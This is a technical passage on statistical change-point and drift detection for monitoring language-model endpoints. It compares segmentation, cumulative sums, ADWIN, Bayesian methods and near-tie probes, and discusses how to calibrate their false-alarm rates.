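Binary segmentation does this greedily. It finds the best single division, keeps it if the gain exceeds the penalty, and repeats the search on each part until no division passes. This is fast, but the first division's gain has to exceed the penalty on its own. If a fault raises the level by 1.5 sigma from day 41 to day 60 in 100 daily readings, the best single division separates 40 normal days from the other 60, which include the 20 faulty days and have a mean only 0.5 sigma higher. Its gain is 6.0 and the penalty is 9.2, so the search stops without detecting the fault. Dividing at both ends of the fault gives a gain of 36 for a penalty of 18.4, so an exact search finds it.

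Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, made the exact search fast with an algorithm they call PELT. It builds on an older recursion. Let F(s) be the lowest total cost for the first s readings. The last stretch must begin just after some earlier reading t, so

F(s) = the minimum over t < s of F(t) + cost(t+1 to s) + penalty

The algorithm sets F(0) to minus the penalty, so that an undivided series incurs no penalty, and works forward one reading at a time. Each step tries every earlier t as the last division, for a total of 66,795 comparisons over a year of daily readings. PELT reduces this number by discarding dates that can no longer improve the result. If F(t) plus the cost of the stretch from t + 1 to s is already at least F(s), then making the last division at s will be at least as good as making it at t, whatever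 readings come later. PELT can therefore drop t permanently and still find the same minimum.

PELT's computing time grows in proportion to the length of the data when the number of changes does too. Monitoring series usually have few changes, which makes the pruning less effective, but they are short enough that this doesn't matter. Killick and colleagues applied both methods to hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic from 2005 to 2012, looking for changes in spread between stormy and calm seasons. PELT found 17 changes, while binary segmentation found six and missed every transition between 2008 and 2012. But the two methods were about equally accurate in their simulations with only two changes, so the choice matters mainly for records with many changes or with faults that came and went.

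The penalty determines how many divisions the search keeps. Two standard choices are Akaike's, which is 2 for each parameter a division adds, and Schwarz's, which is ln n for each, where n is the number of observations. A new level adds two parameters, its mean and its date, so Schwarz's penalty is 2 ln n per division and Akaike's is 4, which is low enough that the search will divide many unchanged series. An analyst can also rerun the search with a range of penalties. A division that remains when the penalty doubles is much better supported than one that disappears after a small increase.

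The minimum segment length, the fewest readings the analyst allows in a stretch, keeps the method from treating a spike as two change points. A single reading five sigma too high in the middle of 100 normal ones forms its own stretch with a gain of 24.8, which exceeds the penalty of 18.4 for two change points. If every stretch must contain at least five readings, the spike has to share one with four normal readings. The mean of that stretch is only one sigma high, so the gain falls to 4.8 and the method no longer reports a change of level. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz add that a minimum length allows a lower threshold at the same false-positive rate, because it rules out change points near the ends of the series. However, the method can't isolate a fault shorter than the minimum. With a five-day minimum, it would have missed the prompt line that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 and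 withdrew after four days.

The cost function can also be based on something other than the mean. To find changes in spread, Killick and colleagues use each stretch's length times the logarithm of its variance, ignoring constants. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) adapts PELT to find changes in the whole distribution without assuming it is normal, but the analyst must still choose the penalty beforehand.

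### Comparing two windows of text

The penalty in a segmentation corrects for searching over many dates but not for rerunning the analysis, so an analyst who reruns it every day needs tests that stay valid under repeated checking. Many monitors use the simpler two-sample tests described earlier, which give a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed). The analyst chooses the date that divides the two samples, so these tests don't estimate when the change happened.

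The Mann-Whitney test compares ranks by counting the pairs, one reading from each window, in which the newer reading is higher. In the fifteen-day example, that count is 42 of 50, compared with about 25 expected by chance, and the p-value is about 0.04. The gain of 3.1 at the same date corresponds to a p-value of 0.08. The two p-values differ because the gain uses the long-run sigma of one point, while these readings varied less than that. Both p-values are valid only if the analyst chose day 6 before seeing the readings.

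The Mann-Whitney test uses ranks, so if the highest reading is 50%, it counts no more than any other highest reading would. The test can miss a change in spread around the same centre, which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to features of the text itself. They had each of five old OpenAI models write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features such as word count, sentiment, vocabulary and perplexity, which is how poorly a reference model, here GPT-2, predicts the text. Comparing perplexity between two halves of the same model's output gave p-values from 0.23 to 0.90, so the test raised no false alarms in five attempts. This is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate, because a test with a true rate of 5% would pass all five checks 77% of the time. Comparing different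 models gave p-values close to zero.

A provider may replace the model while the analyst is still collecting answers, leaving text from both models in the newer window. If a share f of that window comes from the new model, the window's cumulative distribution moves a fraction f of the way from the old model's to the new model's, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is f times the full gap. Between the two most recent models in the study, the full gap in perplexity was 0.365. With 22,000 texts in each window, a gap of 0.013 is significant at the 5% level, so a share of about 3.6% should be detectable. This is consistent with the study's results, in which the test detected differences of 4% and 5% in the mixture and missed differences of 1%. With 500 texts in each window, the gap has to reach 0.086, which requires a share of 24%, or almost two days of answers in a week-long window.

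Other features varied widely in sensitivity. The table shows the percentage of mixture pairs that the test distinguished, with 22,000 texts per mixture.

| Feature | 10% difference | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Emotional tone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of long words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word count did best partly because the newer model produced more than two and a half times as many tokens for the same prompts. A replacement model that wrote responses of the same length would be harder to notice. The share of long words distinguished whole models well but failed on every mixture.

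The sharp drop from 100% to zero is suspicious. With independent samples, even identical mixtures should test as significantly different about 5% of the time. But each model had written only 22,000 texts, so two 22,000-text mixtures that differ by 1% must share most of their texts, which removes most of the chance variation. A real monitor, which collects new answers each time, would show a more gradual decline, with some misses at 4% and some false alarms at zero.

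Dima and colleagues also tested hidden changes to the system prompt. They told Llama 3 70B to write book reviews, then made two altered versions of the prompt by adding a line that called it the saddest or the happiest model ever, along with an instruction to ignore the line. With 3,000 reviews per version, the test easily separated both altered versions from the original. Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line, but also fell to 0.48 with the happy one. A small p-value therefore shows that the output changed, but the direction of the sentiment shift may not indicate the cause.

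### Windows that adjust themselves

Two-window tests require the analyst to choose the window lengths. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), introduced by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà in 2007, chooses them from the data. It keeps a window of recent readings and considers the ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN discards the older readings. *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) describes how the window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. ADWIN outputs an alarm, an estimate of the current mean, and a rough date for the change, based on the position of the cut.

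In the original rule, for scores between 0 and 1, the threshold is

√[ln(4n/δ) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/2]

where n is the length of the window, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the parts, and δ is the permitted false-alarm probability. The formula relies on Hoeffding's bound, which holds for any distribution between 0 and 1 and is therefore very cautious. With 100 daily refusal rates in each part and δ at 0.05, the means have to differ by 31 percentage points. If the analyst feeds in the 500 individual answers from each day instead, the required difference falls to 1.8 points. A refined version that uses the observed variance lowers it to about 0.9. That version would take about two months to detect a rise from 6% to 7% after 100 stable days, while a cumulative sum with a known baseline takes about ten days at a higher risk of false alarms.

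ADWIN can also leave some old readings in the window after a cut. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that, with high probability, ADWIN makes no false cuts, and that its error in estimating the current mean shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of readings since the change. These guarantees apply to the algorithm, but an implementation can fall short of them, as a faulty one found in 2026 did.

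### A probability for every possible date

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks every possible date of the last change by assigning a probability to each run length, the number of readings since that change. At each step a run either grows by one or ends, and the chance that it ends is called the hazard. If the analyst expects a change every 250 readings on average, the hazard is 1/250. The method then multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability of the new reading given the earlier readings in that run, and rescales the results to add up to one.

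For example, suppose the refusal rate has a long-established mean of 6% and a sigma of one point, and the analyst expects any new level to differ from the old one by about three points in either direction. A reading of 9% is about 18 times as likely just after a change as under the old level. With a hazard of 1/250, the probability that the level has changed is then only 7%. If the next reading is also 9%, the probability rises to 83%, because if the level did change, the first reading suggests it is now near 9%, which makes a second 9% likely. With a hazard of 1/1,000, the same two readings give 54%.

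The result is easier to interpret than a p-value because it gives the probability of a recent change and shows how uncertain the date is. But it depends on the hazard, which an analyst with a new model has little basis for choosing. Adams and MacKay used a hazard of 1/250 for both rock measurements from a well and stock returns, and 1/1,000 for coal-mine disasters. They used plots to compare the output with events such as the start of the 1973 oil embargo, but did not count missed or false changes, so the paper offers little evidence about error rates.

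### Prompts on which two answers are nearly tied

All these detectors work better when a change in the model shifts the score a lot, and the analyst can choose probes that make this happen. The near-tie method of Chauvin and colleagues uses prompts on which two first tokens have almost the same logit, the raw score from which the model calculates a token's probability. At temperature T, a difference of g between two logits makes one token e^(g/T) times as likely as the other. If an update moves one of two tied logits by 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 goes from 50–50 to 50.25–49.75, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio is e^10, and the favoured token appears 99.995% of the time. On an ordinary prompt, where one token leads clearly, the model gives the same token before and after the update, so the probe doesn't detect it.

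In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, and Chauvin and colleagues attribute those that do to limited numerical precision and small variations between runs on the server. They found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. In laboratory tests with hourly checks, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 per endpoint per year. The best other method that used only output text reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88.

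In the live run on 53 endpoints over 23 days, the four-day persistence rule worked like a minimum segment length, so changes could be detected on only 16 of the 22 possible dates. The rule's threshold is a distance of 0.5, the point at which a two-way tie becomes a single answer. Besides the redirected Mistral model, a changelog entry about a DeepSeek model may explain two of the eight flagged changes, although the entry came from a different provider than the two providers whose endpoints changed.

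Eight changes in 53 × 23 endpoint-days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies monitored different endpoints, and the near-tie method may respond to smaller changes, but some of the eight could also be false alarms. The live run had no endpoint known to be unchanged, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

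## Why the detectors disagree on the same series

When an analyst runs a z-score rule, a cumulative sum and a segmentation on the same series, often only one of them raises an alarm. Most of these disagreements have ordinary causes, which are easiest to see in series without noise.

### Four worked series

Suppose a score stays exactly at its baseline mean for 60 days and then departs from it. All figures are in units of sigma, and day 1 is the first day of departure. The z-score rule raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 from the baseline mean. The cumulative sum detects only rises, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The segmentation is rerun each day on all n readings so far, with a penalty of 2 ln n per change point and at least five readings in each segment.

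A spike of 4.2 that lasts one day triggers the z-score rule at once. The cumulative sum rises to 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7, then falls by 0.5 a day and is back at zero eight days later. The segmentation has to put the spike in a stretch with at least four zeros, so the mean of that stretch is at most 0.84. The gain is at most 60 × 5 × 0.84²/65, or 3.3, which is less than the penalty of 8.3, so the segmentation reports no change. If stretches could be as short as one reading, it would report a change on the day of the spike, with a gain of 17.4. From the next day, it would need two change points to isolate the spike. The penalty for two would start at 16.5 and grow with the length of the record. On day 18 it would exceed the gain, and the segmentation would stop reporting the change.

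A lasting step of 1 never reaches the z-score limit. The cumulative sum grows by 0.5 a day, so it reaches its threshold of 5 on day 10 and passes it on day 11. The segmentation finds the step on day 10, when the gain of 8.57 (60 × 10/70) exceeds the penalty of 8.50. If the baseline had 10 days instead of 60, the segmentation would not find the step until day 24.

With a slope of 0.1 a day, the cumulative sum starts to grow on day 6. By day t it has reached 0.05 × (t − 5)(t − 4), which is 4.5 on day 14 and 5.5 on day 15. The z-score rule doesn't raise an alarm until day 31, when the reading is 3.1. A z-score rule with a rolling seven-day baseline never raises one, because the mean of the previous seven days is always 0.4 below the current reading. Recalculating sigma from the same seven readings raises the z-score only to 1.9, which is still too low for an alarm.

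The segmentation also detects the slope on day 15, but reports it as a step that began on day 6. From day 34 it reports two steps. On day 60 it reports three, to levels of 1.8, 3.5 and 5.2, although the series was never flat after the baseline.

The effect of a change in spread has to be described with probabilities, because a series without noise has no spread to change. If the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, the limit of 3 is 1.5 of the new standard deviations from the mean, so a reading falls outside it with probability 0.134, or about once in 7.5 days. By Siegmund's formula, the cumulative sum raises an alarm about every 27 days, compared with every 938 days before the change. After 30 days, the segmentation's gain at the true date exceeds the penalty 8% of the time, compared with 0.3% if the spread had not changed. When this happens, the segmentation reports a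 shift in the mean that did not occur.

| Change after 60 baseline days | z-score, limit 3 | Upward cumulative sum | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike of 4.2 for one day | Alarm on day 1 | Peaks at 3.7, no alarm | No change found |
| Lasting step of 1 | No alarm | Alarm on day 11 | Change found on day 10 |
| Slope of 0.1 a day | Alarm on day 31 | Alarm on day 15 | False step on day 15, more later |
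| Spread doubled | Alarm about every 7.5 days | Alarm about every 27 days | Sometimes a false shift in the mean |

### Different kinds of change

Waiting longer won't resolve all the disagreement in the table, because each detector suits a different kind of change. For example, the segmentation finds a lasting fall of 1 on day 10, while a cumulative sum that tracks only rises stays at zero indefinitely.

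Spikes can also set off detectors meant for lasting shifts. Two spikes of 4.2 push the cumulative sum over 5 if no more than four normal days separate them, so two brief server faults in a week can look like a lasting shift. *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (2020) describes a simulation in which outliers made up a fifth of the normal readings. In that simulation, a cumulative sum raised more false alarms than a method that classified spikes and lasting anomalies together, at least when the outliers were extreme.

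Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, cap the loss from any single reading so that segmentation doesn't fit change points to spikes. If the cap is 9, the loss for a reading three sigma from the mean, then isolating the spike of 4.2 in the middle of a record reduces the total loss by at most 9. This is well below the penalty for the two change points needed to isolate it.

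A longer minimum segment also stops spikes from being reported as changes, but if the minimum is too long, the detector can misplace or miss real changes. An example in *cpop* (2022) uses a program of the same name that fits connected straight lines to a series. With no minimum length, the program found 11 change points in noisy data, including three clusters that only fitted the noise. A minimum of 10 removed the clusters. A minimum of 30 forced the first two changes to times 30 and 60, the earliest it allowed, and a minimum of 40 missed the first change.

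Slopes are harder to recognise. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, fitted level stretches to annual temperatures in central England from 1659 to 2020 and found seven change points. Two of them fell on either side of a single cold year, 1740, and the last three stretches rose in steps with the long-term warming. When they allowed each stretch to have its own slope, they found only three change points.

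Fitting both models and keeping the better one can fail when the slope is gentle. Shi and colleagues simulated 500 series with a steady trend like the one in the temperatures since 1772, and the standard criterion chose the trend model in only 18% of them. The slope in the worked example is also hard to identify on day 15, when the false step leaves a misfit of only 1.3. With ordinary noise, an analyst could hardly distinguish that step from a slope. By day 60, the three false steps leave a misfit of 14.8 and incur three penalties, while a line that bends once at the start of the slope fits perfectly.

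Squaring the readings is another way to detect a change of spread with a mean detector. The average squared reading rises from 1 to 4 when the standard deviation doubles, an increase of 2.1 times the standard deviation of a squared reading from an unchanged model. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) reports that this method detects a large change almost as fast as a proper model of the variance, but falls further behind as the change gets smaller.

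A general test is to add an artificial change of each shape, such as a spike or a step, to real scores from a null run and rerun the detectors. If the spike reproduces the observed pattern of alarms and the step does not, the detectors probably disagree because the change was brief.

### Different delays

Detectors can also disagree temporarily about a change that all of them will eventually detect. After a one-sigma upward step, each daily reading has only a 2.28% chance of crossing the upper three-sigma limit, so the z-score rule has a 78% chance (0.9772¹¹) of raising no alarm in the first 11 days. If the cumulative sum raises an alarm on day 11, the absence of a z-score alarm is therefore very weak evidence against a real shift.

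The detectors respond to a large step in the opposite order. If the level rises by 4, the z-score rule raises an alarm on day 1 and the cumulative sum on day 2. The segmentation also reports a change on day 2, but dates it three days too early because its minimum segment length forces it to include three baseline days in the new segment. It dates the change correctly from day 5 onward.

In the retail monitor built by Nesen and colleagues, two alarms for the same event can be far apart. The monitor runs every four hours and scores relevance from 1 to 10. The abrupt check compares the current run with the last 7 days and issues a warning at a drop of 1.5 points. The gradual check compares the last 7 days with the last 30 and issues a warning at a gap of 1.0 point.

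Suppose the mean score drops by 1.6 points and stays down, with no noise. The abrupt check issues warnings for three runs, or half a day, and then stops because the low scores have entered its baseline. The gradual check starts issuing warnings about six days after the drop and stops after about eleven, so neither issues any in between. A steady decline of 0.1 points a day sets off only the gradual check, whose gap settles at 1.15 points, compared with 0.35 for the abrupt check. These figures are calculated from the published thresholds, which the company chose by judgement. Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured the delays or false alarms in practice.

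To test whether timing explains the disagreement, the analyst can estimate the size of the suspected shift, calculate how long each detector usually takes to find a shift of that size, and wait at least as long as the longest of those times. The analyst can also check past alarms, since a rolling detector's alarm may have already ended.

### Unequal false-alarm rates

Suppose a reading of 2.3 sets off a z-score rule with a limit of 2, while an upward cumulative sum stays below its threshold of 5. When nothing has changed, the z-score rule gives a false alarm every 22 readings on average, and the cumulative sum gives one about every 938. Raising the z-score limit to 3.27 would make its false alarms about as rare as the sum's, and the reading of 2.3 would no longer set it off.

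*Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (Ross, 2013) describes the standard procedure for comparing detectors, which is to give them all the same average run length without a change and then compare their delays. The worked example did not match the run lengths. The three-sigma limits cover both directions and have an average run length of 370. Two cumulative sums, one for rises and one for falls, have the same combined run length when the threshold is 4.77. With that threshold, they raise the alarm for the step on day 10 instead of day 11, still raise the alarm for the slope on day 15, and still raise none for the spike. The z-score rule and the cumulative sum therefore disagree in these cases because of their design, not because of their false-alarm rates.

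The segmentation's run length is harder to match to those of the other two detectors. With 70 readings and no change, the gain at a given date exceeds the penalty with probability 0.36%. That is already higher than the z-score rule's 0.27%, and the search tries 61 dates each day. The segmentation therefore probably has the shortest run length of the three, so its one-day lead on the step is not evidence that it is faster.

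The analyst can measure the search's run length by simulating unchanged series, rerunning the search after every new reading, and recording when it first reports a change. If the average is too short, the analyst has to raise the penalty. Ross used two million simulated series to set thresholds for a similar daily search. For a run length of 500, his formula gives a threshold of about 16 at the 70th reading, nearly twice the 8.5 used here. His threshold is higher partly because his statistic also reacts to changes in spread.

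Two detectors with the same threshold can still raise alarms at different times. *E-detectors* (2022) applies two detectors to eight seasons of sports results, using a shared threshold that guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000. One adds up the evidence over every possible starting date and raised its alarm on 10 March 2015. The other, a form of cumulative sum, uses only the starting date with the strongest evidence and raised its alarm on 6 February 2016, almost 11 months later. A sum of positive numbers is never smaller than the largest of them, so at a shared threshold the cumulative sum can never raise its alarm first. Its true average run length is also longer.

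Matching detectors' false-alarm rates can change which one looks best. *What Changed?* (2026) compares detectors on simulated data streams, first with a software library's default settings and then with settings that gave no false alarms on unchanged streams. At the defaults, the Page-Hinkley test missed 5% of the changes and had a false-alarm rate of 13%. At the stricter setting, it missed every change in one of the main test streams. The study used only ten random seeds and argues for its own detector, so the exact rates are less important than how much they changed.

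Engineers have had the same trouble with control charts. One group reported that an exponentially weighted moving average with four extra alarm rules generally outperformed the other charts it compared. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) repeats the comparison with ordinary moving averages that give slightly less weight to the newest reading. The ordinary charts had shorter delays for every size of shift in the original study.

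A single run length can also mislead, because detectors with the same average may give false alarms at very different times. If half of a detector's false alarms come on day 20 and half on day 720, the average is 370 days, but the analyst has a 50% chance of a false alarm in the first month. With three-sigma limits, which have the same average, the chance is 8%. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) makes this objection and controls the probability of a false alarm instead. Repeating the comparison at several run lengths also helps. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) does this by varying the threshold and plotting delay against run length.

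Matched settings may not carry over from one language model to another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) monitored 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track something like a budget or an inventory, with one reading per turn. He used GPT-4o-mini to set the threshold for a cumulative sum of accuracy, and it gave no false alarms in 12 conversations of constant difficulty. With Llama 3 70B, the same threshold gave 3 false alarms in 12 conversations. Counts this small could differ by chance, but the difference is a reason to calibrate the threshold separately for each model.

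### Different baselines

The slope in the worked example set off a z-score rule with a fixed baseline but never set off the same rule with a rolling one. The Page-Hinkley test can disagree with an ordinary cumulative sum for the same reason, because its reference mean also moves. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), researchers who study drift in data streams often use this test but seldom discuss how much the series normally varies.

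The length of the baseline matters too. Ross gave his detector no baseline values, so it had to estimate them from the readings before the change. The table shows the detector's average delay with the run length fixed at 500.

| Change | 25 readings before it | 100 readings before it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 0.5 sigma | 335 | 107 |
| Mean shifts by 1 sigma | 64 | 17.5 |
| Mean shifts by 2 sigma | 7.2 | 5.5 |
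| Standard deviation doubles | 125 | 15 |

With 25 earlier readings, the detector finds a half-sigma shift too slowly to be of much use, but it finds a two-sigma shift almost as easily as it does with 100 readings. After a small change early in a series, a detector with a supplied baseline can therefore disagree for months with one that estimates its own.

In Şenol's study, when the models saw the full history of the conversation, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, even if the questions never got harder. The fall began before any detector had collected a baseline, so the detectors treated the degraded performance as normal. In another part of the study, the questions became harder at turn 34, but the monitor averaged 20 readings and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. A cumulative sum of single readings, with turns 1 to 30 as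 its baseline, had no such blind period. On simulated data, it caught a drop in accuracy of 0.3 within three turns in 45% of cases, while the original monitor caught none.

To test whether different baselines cause the disagreement, the analyst can rerun every detector with the same baseline readings, mean and sigma. If the disagreement disappears, the analyst still has to decide which baseline represents normal behaviour. The analyst should also plot the baseline, since a change inside it will distort every comparison.

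A software bug can look like a difference in method. Şenol's implementation of ADWIN, which adjusts its window size automatically, never raised an alarm because the code left out a term in the threshold. Fixing the bug did not change his conclusions. Testing each detector on a series with a large artificial step before using it would expose this kind of bug in minutes.

### Chance near a threshold

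On day 10 of the worked step, the segmentation's gain was 8.57, just above its penalty of 8.50. With ordinary daily variation, the gain on that day would fall between about 4 and 15 two-thirds of the time, so noise could easily put it below the penalty. The cumulative sum would be just as uncertain, because the noise in a total of ten readings has a standard deviation of 3.2. Either detector could raise an alarm several days before the other by chance.

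A quick check is to move every threshold up and down by 10%. In the fifteen-day refusal series, the cumulative sum reached 4.9 on day 13 and 5.2 on day 14. It raises its alarm on day 12 with a threshold of 4.1, day 13 with 4.5, day 14 with 5.0 and day 15 with 5.5. An analyst should not read much into a one-day difference in a series like this.

When a single reading is just over the limit, repeating the probes is more informative. After a reading of 3.1, for example, a second independent reading will exceed 2 only 2.3% of the time if the model has not changed, but 86% of the time if the true level is now 3.1. A second run on the same day does not remove errors whose cause lasts all day, such as a slow server.

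### The "Boiling Frog" experiments

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, compared three families of detector on gradual drift, using world models from reinforcement learning rather than language models. A world model here is a small neural network that predicts what a simulated robot will sense next, and the detectors monitor its prediction error. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the robot's readings of its own speed, testing 16 rates of growth. One family used z-scores, one used the variance of the prediction error, and one used high percentiles of the baseline errors.

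Every detector went from almost never flagging the drift to almost always flagging it over a narrow range of drift rates, and the location of that range depended on the detector's settings. For the z-score family on one robot, changing the settings moved the range from a drift rate of 0.0003 to 0.004, a factor of about 13.

Unequal false-alarm rates seem to explain most of the disagreement on a robot called Walker2d. Depending on the detector, 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift triggered an alarm. To correct for this, Hong subtracted each detector's false-alarm rate from its detection rate and divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. A detection rate of 50% becomes 43% for a detector with 12% false alarms, but only 11% for one with 44%. After this correction, the z-score detectors agreed on a threshold of about 0.002. The correction is cruder than retuning the detectors to a common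 false-alarm rate, and the result comes from one robot.

All three families failed to detect an error that rose and fell in a regular wave. Hong concludes that no detector could find such drift because it does not show up in the prediction error. That may be right, but the wave was also much smaller than the steady drift it was compared with. The chosen setting is the amount the steady drift grows at each simulation step, but for the wave it is the maximum size. At 0.01, the steady drift reaches 7 over the 700 steps left in an episode, while the wave never exceeds 0.01. At low settings, the wave may therefore have been too small to detect, though Hong also reports no detections at the largest setting, 0.5.

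Two further results show limits on what any choice of detector can achieve. Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell about 25 steps after a moderately strong drift began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps to detect it. A cumulative sum raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift, which Hong attributes to prediction errors that vary over time even when nothing is wrong. A rate that high shows the settings did not fit the noise, but not how the cumulative sum would compare with the other detectors if all had the same false-alarm rate.

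### A guide to the patterns

The table applies when the analyst has already matched the run lengths and baselines. Noise can produce any of the patterns, so each interpretation is a first guess to check.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the z-score rule, once | Spike or chance | Error logs, and a repeat of the probes |
| Z-score alarms on both sides of the mean | Wider spread | A detector on the squared readings |
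| Cumulative sum and segmentation, but not the z-score rule | Small lasting shift | Average level before and after the estimated date |
| Only the cumulative sum | Recent small shift, several spikes, or a wrong baseline mean | Whether the sum has been climbing since monitoring began |
| Only the segmentation | A fall, if the cumulative sum covers only rises, or a change inside the baseline | A second sum for falls, and a plot of the baseline |
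| Several steps in the same direction | Slope | A fit with a straight line |
| Fixed baseline, but not the rolling one | Slope, or a step that the rolling baseline has absorbed | Past alarms from the rolling detector |
| Rolling baseline, but not the fixed one | Return to normal after a long departure | The level before the departure |
| All three | Large lasting change in the scores | Whether the probes, judge or software changed that day |
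| None | No change large enough to detect, or a score that does not reflect the change | An artificial shift, and a different score |

Agreement among all three detectors is weaker evidence than it looks because they use the same readings. For example, a step caused by a change of judge can set off all three.

When detectors agree that nothing has changed, their agreement has the same weakness. In Şenol's long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor set to detect only falls in similarity would have raised no alarm with any detector, and one set to detect rises as well could have reported the failure as an improvement.

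## False-alarm rates, calculated and measured

The run lengths given so far mostly assume a single series of independent, normally distributed readings with a known baseline. A working monitor usually tracks many series, estimates each baseline from a few weeks of data and takes readings that are positively correlated over time. It therefore usually raises false alarms more often than the formulas predict, and an analyst has to measure the actual rate.

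### Per check, per series and per fleet

Many drift-detection tools set the false-alarm rate per check. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, for example, describes two-sample tests that report drift when the p-value falls below a chosen threshold. If an analyst sets the threshold at 5% and tests fresh data every day, an unchanged series gives a false alarm every 20 days on average.

Three-sigma limits are much stricter, with a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per check, or one per series in about 370 days. But a fleet of 25 models with three scores each has 75 series, so it gives a false alarm about every 4.9 days, or 74 a year. If the series are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any day is 18%.

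Dependence between the series doesn't change the average of 74 false alarms a year, but it bunches them together. If all 75 series had identical noise, the analyst would see no alarms for about a year and then 75 on one day.

Keeping the whole fleet to one false alarm a year requires a run length of 75 × 365, or about 27,400 days, for each series. Limits on single readings must then widen from 3 to 4.13 sigma, which raises the average delay after a one-sigma shift from 44 days to more than 1,100. A two-sided cumulative sum with k = 0.5 needs a threshold of about 9 instead of 5, by Siegmund's formula, but its delay rises only from 10 days to 18, so its advantage over single-reading limits grows with the size of the fleet.

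### Short baselines, skewed scores and autocorrelation

Suppose the analyst estimates the mean and sigma from a baseline of independent, normally distributed readings and sets three-sigma limits. The next table gives the chance that a later reading from an unchanged model falls outside those limits. Each figure is an average over possible baselines, calculated with Student's t distribution.

| Readings in the baseline | False-alarm rate per check | False alarms per day in 75 series |
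|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.86% | 0.65 |
| 60 | 0.42% | 0.32 |
| Known exactly | 0.27% | 0.20 |

With ten-day baselines, the fleet gives seven times as many false alarms as the usual 0.27% rate implies. Most come from the few series whose baselines happened to look unusually steady, and those series keep raising alarms until the analyst recalculates their limits.

Skewed scores also raise the false-alarm rate. In SigmaXL's example, strong skew cut the run length of three-sigma limits from 370 readings to about 55. Skew affects a cumulative sum less because totals of several readings are less skewed than single readings. For exponentially distributed readings, which have the same skew as SigmaXL's example, solving the run-length equation for a two-sided sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives about 190 readings, compared with 465 for normally distributed readings. Pass rates near 100%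 have their long tail on the low side, so the extra false alarms look like declines.

Autocorrelation affects a cumulative sum more than it affects three-sigma limits. If sigma is correct, three-sigma limits still give false alarms on 0.27% of checks, but the alarms cluster. A cumulative sum's run length before a false alarm can fall several-fold, because neighbouring errors in the same direction add up instead of cancelling.

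Suppose readings one day apart have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.3 for each further day. Over long stretches, the variance of the total is (1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 1.86, times what it would be with independent readings, so the sum behaves roughly as if sigma were √1.86, or 1.36, times as large. Dividing k = 0.5 and h = 5 by 1.36 gives 0.37 and 3.7. With these values, Siegmund's formula gives a two-sided run length of about 56 readings instead of 469. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the formula's correction for overshoot assumes independent readings.

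Raising the threshold from 5 to about 8.7 restores the run length, by the same approximation. The higher threshold also increases the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10 readings to 17.

### AI Stupid Level's rules

AI Stupid Level is a commercial website that has run its own tests on language models since August 2025. It publishes its detection rules in *How we test AI models and detect drift*, so an outsider can recalculate some of its figures. A coding suite runs every four hours, and suites for reasoning and tool use run once a day. Each suite produces a score from 0 to 100.

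Each suite has a separate Page-Hinkley detector for each model, which runs on daily results and detects only falls. Its slack is one point and its threshold is 30 points. For tool use, the noisiest suite, the threshold is 50 points and the total must stay above it for three consecutive daily runs. A detector needs ten daily results before it can raise an alarm, and it resets after each alarm.

A second detector, the hourly canary, checks for sudden collapses. Each hour, the tracker gives every model two short programming problems, twice each. It then uses Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spreads, to compare scores from the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours separately with those from the week before. It records an incident only if scores fall by at least 12 points with p below 0.01.

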